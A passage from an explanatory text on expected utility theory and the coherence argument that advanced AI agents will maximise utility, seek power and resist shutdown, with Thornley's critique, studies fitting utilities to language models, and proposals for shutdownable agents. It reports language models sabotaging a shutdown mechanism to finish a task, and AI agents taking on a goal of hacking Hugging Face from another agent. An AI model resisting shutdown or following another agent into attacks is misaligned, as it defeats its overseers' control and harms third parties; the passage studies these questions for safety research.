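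The restriction is a claim about what it is rational to want. Someone who agrees with David Hume that no desire for a particular outcome is irrational in itself cannot use it, so for them the charge of emptiness stands as far as rationality is concerned. An observer who only wants to predict behaviour can instead fix the list of outcomes in advance, as experimenters do when they treat the outcomes of the Allais gambles as sums of money. The axioms then yield testable predictions, but a failed prediction may mean either that people violate independence or that they care about more than the money.

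## The argument that advanced artificial agents will maximise expected utility

In 2007 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro used expected utility theory to predict the behaviour of AI systems that nobody had yet built. He argued that a system's preferences must have an expected-utility representation unless the system has "vulnerabilities", which make it lose resources without benefit. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky gave a well-known version of the argument in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). In outline, it runs:

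- Theorems show that an agent without an expected-utility representation is liable to pursue dominated strategies.
- Sufficiently advanced artificial agents will not pursue dominated strategies.
- So sufficiently advanced artificial agents will have an expected-utility representation.

Authors who accept this argument often infer that advanced artificial agents will pursue goals, gather power and resources to achieve them, and resist being shut down.

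Yudkowsky illustrates the first premise with a fruit trader, Alice, who starts with 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades the 8 apples for 2 oranges, then one orange for 2 apples, then another orange for 3 apples. The first trade makes sense only if an orange is worth at least 4 apples, and the second only if it is worth at most 2. No relative value fits both trades, and Alice ends up with 5 apples and 1 orange, 3 apples fewer than she started with.

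His example for independence is an agent with preferences like those in Allais's choices. It prefers a certain $1 million to a 90 per cent chance of $5 million, but prefers a 45 per cent chance of $5 million to a 50 per cent chance of $1 million. A coin toss will decide whether the agent gets anything. If it wins, a switch determines which of the first two options it gets, and the switch is initially set to the certain million. The agent pays a penny to change the setting before the toss, and if it wins, it pays another penny to change it back. An agent that foresaw the second payment would refuse to make the first, so the example works only against short-sighted agents. Gustafsson's decision trees work against others, but they need further premises.

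Yudkowsky writes that failing to look like an expected-utility maximiser "does always correspond to employing dominated strategies". He is more cautious in a footnote, where he describes his examples as intuitive arguments that a coherence theorem ought to exist, not as proofs. He thinks the real argument for expected utility is Wald's complete class theorem. He also hedges his conclusion about AI, which is that a machine would by default look to us at least approximately like an expected-utility maximiser if we could not see it making circular choices.

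### Thornley's check of the theorems

Thornley defines a coherence theorem as one stating that an agent is liable to pursue dominated strategies unless it can be represented as maximising expected utility. He reviews the results that authors have cited and concludes that none is a coherence theorem in this sense.

| Result | What it establishes | What the argument still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern, Savage and Bolker–Jeffrey theorems | Preferences that satisfy the axioms have an expected-utility representation | A link between violating the axioms and dominated strategies |
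| Dutch book theorem | Degrees of belief that violate the probability axioms allow a sure loss | Requirements on preferences, not only on beliefs |
| Cox's theorem | Degrees of belief that meet certain conditions match probabilities | Requirements on preferences, and a link to dominated strategies |
| Complete class theorem | Undominated decision rules maximise expected utility for some probabilities | A reason for completeness and transitivity, which the theorem assumes |
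| Omohundro's derivation | Agents with cyclic preferences waste resources | A reason for completeness and continuity |
| Gustafsson's money pumps | Agents who violate an axiom pursue dominated strategies if they choose in certain ways | A reason to think that artificial agents will choose in those ways |

Thornley slightly underrates Dutch book arguments in saying that they place no constraints on preferences, since de Finetti's prices are preferences between gambles and sums of money. Diecidue and Wakker's version of de Finetti's result resembles the theorem Thornley was looking for, but it assumes completeness and covers only gambles that pay in a single good.

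Thornley could have made a stronger case against the argument from Wald's complete class theorem. Besides completeness, the theorem assumes that the agent judges random choices by their expected loss, which the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem derives from axioms that include independence. Someone who doubts independence therefore has as much reason to reject the argument as someone who doubts completeness.

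### The dispute about the word "coherence"

Several critics replied that Thornley was objecting only to terminology. They said that the theorems do concern coherent choice, and that a one-sentence summary of any theorem leaves out some of its assumptions. Yudkowsky describes the family of theorems more loosely than Thornley defines it: "If you are not shooting yourself in the foot in sense X", you have "coherence property Y".

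One critic proved a small theorem of this type. Suppose that for any two possible worlds, there is an amount of money an agent in the first would pay to move to the second, which is negative if the agent would have to be paid to move. Suppose also that the agent never pays a positive total for a series of moves that ends where it started. Then if the agent would pay to move from world 1 to world 2, and from 2 to 3, it must demand money to move from 3 to 1. Otherwise the round trip would cost it money.

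Thornley accepts the proof but notes that it rules out only cycles, which is much weaker than showing that agents maximise expected utility. The set-up also excludes his policy for avoiding money pumps, because the agent's price depends only on its current state and the states it could move to, not on the options it has refused.

The critics are right that "coherence theorem" can have a broader meaning, but the argument about AI needs a first premise that is both true and strong enough to support the conclusion. No known theorem supports the premise as Thornley reads it. Adding completeness and the other missing assumptions makes it true, but the conclusion then covers only agents that satisfy them. By the end of their exchange, Thornley and the critic with the small theorem agreed on nearly all of this, and disagreed mainly about whether earlier authors had made a mistake or just written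 imprecisely.

A more substantial reply is that decision theory concerns outward behaviour. An agent with preferential gaps that follows Thornley's policy will settle on one option and stick to it, and an observer may be unable to tell it from an agent with complete preferences. The earlier point about trammelling partly supports this, but the observer can find a matching utility function only after the agent has acted. The argument about AI is meant to predict what agents will do, which requires knowing what their preferences are about.

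Thornley's example is an agent that pays to swap vanilla ice cream for strawberry, strawberry for chocolate, and chocolate for vanilla. If it cares about flavours, it is wasting money, and we should expect a capable agent to stop. But it may instead care about making a certain series of trades, in which case it is getting what it wants and will carry on. Its behaviour so far fits both descriptions. Once we specify that it cares about flavours, we can also test for gaps in its preferences by checking whether a slightly better version of one flavour changes its choice.

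Another critic asked for an example of a powerful agent that steers the future, avoids dominated strategies and still doesn't look like an expected-utility maximiser. The critic thought that saying Wald's theorem doesn't apply to agents with gaps in their preferences was like saying it doesn't apply to a rock. Thornley answered that a rock can be represented as indifferent between all options, which would make its preferences complete. His own example is an arbitrarily powerful agent that prefers A to A−, a slightly worse version of A, but ranks neither against B. This description is consistent, but nobody has built such an agent and shown that it is both powerful and stable.

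### From a requirement of rationality to a prediction

Gustafsson argues that rationality requires agents to satisfy the axioms, but the second premise of the argument about AI is a prediction about what machines will do. People often violate the axioms, so even a perfect argument that they shouldn't would not show that machines will satisfy them. For the prediction to hold, something must remove the violations, such as training, competition between systems or a system's changes to itself.

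Training and competition respond to actual losses. Gustafsson's argument doesn't depend on how likely anyone is to face a money pump, but a prediction that advanced agents will maximise expected utility does. If nobody ever exploits an agent's preferences, training has nothing to correct and competitors gain no advantage. One of Thornley's critics noted that a powerful AI system could satisfy the axioms in everything except one trivial matter that never arises. No utility function would represent all its preferences, but treating it as a maximiser would do no harm. Selection can therefore support at most an approximate claim about choices that come up often or have high stakes.

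Even when a gap in an agent's preferences causes losses, the agent can stop losing without filling the gap. It can adopt Thornley's policy, or plan ahead for an outcome to which it prefers no other. Selection against dominated strategies favours complete preferences over these alternatives only if complete preferences are easier to learn or take less computation to use. That might be so, since a single utility function is simple to apply and Thornley's policy requires a memory of past options, but neither Omohundro's argument nor Yudkowsky's examples establish it.

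Yudkowsky acknowledges that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation, but argues that if a machine is much more intelligent than we are, we won't notice its remaining mistakes, so we may as well think of it as coherent. This is reasonable for subtle errors of calculation, but not for gaps in the machine's preferences, which we could notice without great intelligence by making it a few offers with small improvements.

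### From a representation to goals

Even if both premises are true and advanced agents have expected-utility representations, it does not follow that they will seek power. In Shah's construction, any behaviour maximises the expected value of some function over whole histories of the world. To predict that an agent will gather resources, we have to know that it wants something that resources help to bring about. An agent that cares only about keeping its next answer under ten words has a utility function but little reason to gather resources. One of Thornley's critics, who defends the theorems, agrees that they cannot support the case for AI risk by themselves. He thinks one must also argue that AI systems will be goal-directed, and that there are plausible arguments for this that do not rely on coherence.

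Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, follows the philosopher Daniel Dennett in attributing goals and beliefs to a system when doing so helps to describe and predict its behaviour. Levine's example is an incident in July 2026, when hundreds of AI agents adopted the goal of hacking Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Another AI agent, not a human, had given them this goal. We can describe them as pursuing it without first checking whether their preferences satisfy independence. Levine thinks we still need definitions precise enough for researchers to measure a system's goals and beliefs, or find that it has none.

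An agent can also be goal-directed without an expected-utility representation. For example, an agent might have two utility functions that rank many options differently but both increase with its wealth. Such an agent has preferential gaps, but it strictly prefers more money to less, other things being equal, and will work to get it. If Thornley is right, one argument for expecting dangerous goals fails, but agents with incomplete preferences could still be dangerous.

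### Utilities fitted to the choices of language models

Researchers have recently begun to measure how far language models satisfy the axioms. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". They showed pairs of these outcomes to 18 open and 5 proprietary models and required the answer "A" or "B". They presented each pair in both orders, usually asked each question ten times, and recorded how often the model chose each outcome.

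They then fitted a statistical model that the psychologist Louis Thurstone introduced in the 1920s. Each outcome x has a utility that varies randomly around a mean μ(x) with standard deviation σ(x), and the language model picks whichever outcome has the higher utility at that moment. The chance that it picks x over y is then

Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²) ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Mazeika and colleagues tested the fitted utilities on choices they had held back, and found that the predictions were more accurate for larger models. They also sampled sets of three outcomes and looked for cycles. Random answers would produce a cycle in a quarter of such sets, and the largest models produced one in less than 1 per cent.

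This is good evidence of near-transitivity, at least for strict preferences, but the evidence for completeness is much weaker. As a proxy for completeness, Mazeika and colleagues used decisiveness, which is how consistently a model chooses the same outcome when the order of the options is swapped. Larger models were more decisive. When a model was not decisive, it often gave the same letter in both orders. GPT-4o favoured "A" in such cases and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured "B". Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as the models' way of expressing indifference, since averaging over the two orders improves the fit. But a model with a preferential gap also has to give a letter, and could behave in the same way.

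A good fit does not rule out gaps either. Suppose a language model always picks an improved legal career over the original one, but picks each of them over a career in music about half the time. This is the pattern that Raz's example leads us to expect from someone with a gap. Thurstone's model can reproduce it:

| | Mean utility | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Improved legal career | 1 | 0.1 |
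| Original legal career | 0 | 0.1 |
| Career in music | 0.5 | 20 |

The formula gives the improved legal career a nearly 100 per cent chance of being picked over the original and a 51 per cent chance of being picked over music. The original legal career has a 49 per cent chance against music. The large standard deviation for music represents a gap in the preferences, although it looks like noise around an exact utility. The formula would no longer fit if the list also contained an improved music career that the language model always picked over the original music career. An experiment would therefore need slightly better versions of both options to detect gaps.

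Mazeika and colleagues fitted utilities to lotteries, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, and compared each lottery's utility with the expected utility of its outcomes. The average difference was smaller in larger models. This was also true when the models had to estimate the probabilities themselves, such as the chance that a candidate would win a future election. These results fit expected utility theory, but they don't test independence or continuity separately, and a small average difference can hide violations for particular lotteries.

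The comparison can also fail for an agent that satisfies every axiom. The fitted utilities get their scale from how consistently a model chooses between outcomes, whereas von Neumann and Morgenstern's get theirs from choices between lotteries. If an agent always made the same choice between any two outcomes, those choices would reveal only how it ranks the outcomes. The differences between its fitted utilities could then be wrong even if it maximised expected utility.

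Mazeika and colleagues also asked models open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire, and checked whether the answer was the option with the highest fitted utility. For the largest models, it was in more than 60 per cent of cases. So the utilities help to predict what models say outside the forced choices, though the predictions are often wrong.

Even if larger models do come closer to maximising expected utility, the pressure described in the coherence argument need not be the cause. The study also found that different models' utilities become more similar as the models grow, and it suggests that overlap in their training data explains this. Larger models may be consistent because they are better at reproducing rankings common in human writing, rather than because anyone exploited inconsistent models.

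### Two studies of the axioms

In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) tested models directly on completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity, with a set of questions for each, and scored them by the share of decisions that satisfied the axioms. Across several families and sizes, models that wrote out their reasoning before answering scored higher than models that answered at once. But some of the questions gave the model a clear goal, so the score reflects both how consistent the model's own preferences are and how well it can apply a goal it has just read.

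In more detailed tests of a small reasoning model, Qwen3-4B, Tak and colleagues found that it came close to maximising expected money. It switched from the certain sum to the gamble almost exactly where the gamble's expected value became higher. When prompted to feel fear, it almost never gambled at any of the odds tested. If it still refused however close to certain a win became, it would violate continuity, because the prize was worth more than the certain sum.

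The same model strongly preferred a bet with a known 50 per cent chance of winning to a bet on an unknown mixture of colours. One such choice is consistent with Savage's axioms, because the model may assign the winning colour a probability below 50 per cent. But if it still preferred the known chance after the winning colour changed, it would violate the axioms, as many people do with Ellsberg's urn.

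Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, studied twelve models that answer without reasoning first. Each question described two or three portfolios by their expected return and standard deviation, for example 5 and 10 per cent for one and 12 and 20 per cent for another. The model chose one with a single token, the smallest unit of its output. For open models, they could read the internal scores that determine the probability of each answer, and they treated these scores as utilities.

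Their tests have familiar names but often test conditions other than the ones those names usually refer to. "Completeness" means that the model chooses one of the options it was given, which an agent with incomplete preferences can easily do. "Continuity" means that the model becomes indifferent at some point as one portfolio gradually improves, but the portfolios vary in return and risk, not by mixing lotteries. "Independence of irrelevant alternatives" means that adding a clearly worse third portfolio doesn't change the odds of choosing the first over the second.

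| | Mazeika and colleagues | Tak and colleagues | Buchanan and Foster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | decisiveness as a proxy | tested | only whether the answer is on the menu |
| Transitivity | cycles of three outcomes | tested | consistency across three pairs |
| Independence | only through the utilities of lotteries | tested | not tested |
| Continuity | not tested | tested | a related condition |

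Buchanan and Foster found that the models scored at or near the maximum on their measures of transitivity and continuity. The models also nearly always favoured a portfolio with a higher return and a lower risk. They did worse when only the presentation changed. Moving a portfolio to another position or adding the worse third option could change the portfolio's score. These changes mostly affected how strongly a model preferred one portfolio, not which one it preferred, so they altered choices only when the model was nearly indifferent.

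All twelve models were averse to risk, to different degrees. To measure their risk aversion, Buchanan and Foster assumed that the value of a portfolio is its expected return minus β times the expected square of its return. This is the expected value of a quadratic utility function, so the measurement assumes the independence axiom and cannot test it. In the example above, a model with β greater than about 1.67 picks the safer portfolio. Buchanan and Foster also trained one open model to have a chosen value of β, with high precision. Developers can therefore shape at least this part of a model's preferences directly, whatever preferences selection would have produced.

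Asking a model separate questions also shows little about how it would handle a series of trades described to it in advance, which is the situation in money-pump arguments.

### The case for incomplete preferences in AI systems

If the coherence argument worked, it would be pointless to give AI systems incomplete preferences, because advanced systems would end up completing them. Thornley wants to give AI systems such preferences to solve the shutdown problem, which is the problem of designing an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to cause or prevent the pressing, and is otherwise useful. He proved that an agent that prefers the button to stay unpressed will try to prevent the pressing, and that an agent that prefers it to be pressed will try to cause it. He also proved that an agent discriminating enough to be useful will often have one of these preferences.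 He thinks earlier researchers failed to solve the problem because they considered only complete preferences.

Indifference to the button is too easily lost to help. If staying switched on lets the agent do slightly more of its task, it has a reason to protect itself. A preferential gap can persist despite such advantages, so an agent with a gap between an early and a late shutdown need not prefer to give up even a little to influence the button. Designers still have to ensure that the gap is in the right place and that trammelling doesn't lead the agent to act as if it had a ranking.

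Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) give a different argument for incompleteness in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*. They study a game in which a robot learns a person's preferences from her choices, and can then act, do nothing or leave the decision to her. The robot always remains under her supervision if she is fully rational, but if she makes mistakes, it remains under her supervision only if it accounts for its uncertainty about what she wants.

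This argument is primarily about people's incomplete preferences. Developers often train language models on people's choices between two answers, with no way to say that the answers are incomparable. Someone who has to choose anyway may pick one answer today and the other tomorrow. A robot that assumes this person's preferences are complete will interpret the change as a mistake, which gives it less reason to defer to them. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that the robot must be able to represent gaps in human preferences. A robot with complete preferences of its own could do this, so the conclusion does not directly support Thornley's proposal.

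Benavoli and colleagues drop the continuity axiom to address the shutdown problem. They cite an experiment in which several language models, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, sometimes sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. If the utility of obeying is simply added to the utility of the task, a valuable enough task will outweigh obedience. If the penalty for evading shutdown is 100, for example, an agent will evade it for a task worth 101. They propose a lexicographic ranking, in which a shutdown instruction takes priority over any amount of success at the task.

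"Requires" in their title is too strong if the agent chooses from a finite list of options, because a large enough finite penalty then gives the same ranking as lexical priority, as it does for the traveller who puts safety before coffee. Lexical priority still has the advantage that designers don't need to know in advance how large the penalty must be. But if almost every action slightly changes the chance of disobeying a future instruction, an agent that always minimises this chance will hardly ever consider its task, just as the traveller would hardly ever consider coffee. The priority would therefore have to apply to instructions the agent has received, not to every small risk of disobedience later.
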